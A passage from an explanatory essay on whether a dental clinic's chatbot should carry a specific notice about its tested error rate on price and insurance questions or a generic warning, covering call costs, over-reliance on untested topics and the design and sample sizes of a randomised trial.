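If patients ask 50 questions a month about prices and insurance and the notice leads them to phone about every one, reception takes 50 calls to catch seven or eight errors. At three minutes each, the calls take two and a half hours of work, which costs the clinic about €63 a month. Under the earlier assumptions, the calls would spare three patients a month a loss of €300 each, so the notice is well worth it for patients. But the clinic expected to pay only about €18 a month in claims, so it would spend more than it saves unless patients who trust it more are also more likely to stay.

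Having the chatbot send insurance questions to reception would still be safer than any notice. The notice makes most sense when the vendor's product can't do that, or when a probably correct answer is useful outside opening hours.

### Trusting the untested rest

In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people who saw descriptions of the AI's weak spots tended to rely on it more for everything else. This was the most consistent effect, and the researchers had not expected it. They think the AI seemed more dependable once people knew where it made errors. The extra reliance helped participants because the AI was right on 95% of the other items.

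The clinic's chatbot may also be unreliable on topics the receptionist didn't test. For example, a patient might ask whether she can take ibuprofen after an extraction. The test included no questions about medicines, so nobody knows how often the chatbot answers them incorrectly. Because the notice lists only prices and insurance as problems, the patient may conclude that the chatbot's answers about medicines are reliable. A general warning would at least give her no reason to think so.

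The clinic could close the gap in the notice's wording by adding six words, "For anything else, please phone us". A better option would be for the chatbot to decline questions about anything except opening hours, bookings, prices and insurance, so that patients don't receive untested answers. The clinic would have to test that too, since the chatbot might still answer a medical question phrased as a booking question, such as "Do I need to come in if my gum is still bleeding?"

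Even the tested part is less certain than the notice implies, and a change of model could make the notice wrong, while "AI can make mistakes" would still be true. A clinic that will not repeat its test shouldn't post a specific notice.

### A trial of the two notices

A chatbot's accuracy does not show how well people will do when they use it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using whatever they normally would. A trial of the clinic's notice therefore has to measure what patients do.

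The study could start online, using a copy of the clinic's chat window with prewritten answers. Each participant would receive a short description of a patient with an insurance plan, a damaged tooth and a budget. They would ask the chatbot nine set questions and make a decision after each reply.

| Questions about | Chatbot's answers | What a good notice should lead people to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and bookings | 3 right | Accept the answer |
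| Prices and insurance | 3 right, 1 wrong | Phone reception |
| Care after treatment, absent from the clinic's test | 1 right, 1 wrong | Phone reception |

Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared people's scrutiny of riskier and safer kinds of content, so the mix of questions would be new. It would also keep most answers right, whereas half of the answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were wrong, which they list as a limitation.

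The researchers would show a random half of the participants the generic warning and the other half the clinic's notice. Within each half, some would see the text only when the chat opened, and the others would also see it above replies about prices and insurance. This split would let the researchers tell whether a difference came from the wording or the placement.

Participants could check any answer by pressing a button to "phone" reception, which would take a minute and always give the right answer, or by opening the plan's booklet, where they might read the wrong line. The researchers would pay a bonus for each correct decision and a smaller one for finishing quickly, so that checking would have a downside, as it does in life. They would record who tried to check, who found the right answer and what each person decided. They should ask about doubt only at the end, because asking people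 whether they believe an answer makes them more suspicious of the next one.

Bo, Wan and Anderson had people answer alone first, but the researchers should skip that step because patients rarely commit to a guess about their cover before asking.

The clinic's notice would be judged better if fewer people acted on the wrong insurance answer, about as many accepted the right answers on hours, and no more people than before acted on the wrong advice about care after treatment. The trial would need about 270 people for each wording to detect a fall from 56% to 44% in the share who act on the wrong insurance answer, by the formula used earlier for the field study.

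Over-trust is likely to be subtler, and a trial of that size could miss it. If the clinic's notice raised the share of people who followed the wrong advice on care after treatment from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,560 people for each wording to have the same chance of detecting the increase. Researchers who tested 540 people could therefore endorse a notice that makes some patients less safe.

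If the notice did well online, a vendor could try it with real patients. Each participating clinic would first need its own test, because "6 of 40" has to be true of the chatbot on that clinic's website. Testing 100 clinics at three hours and twenty minutes each would take about 333 hours.
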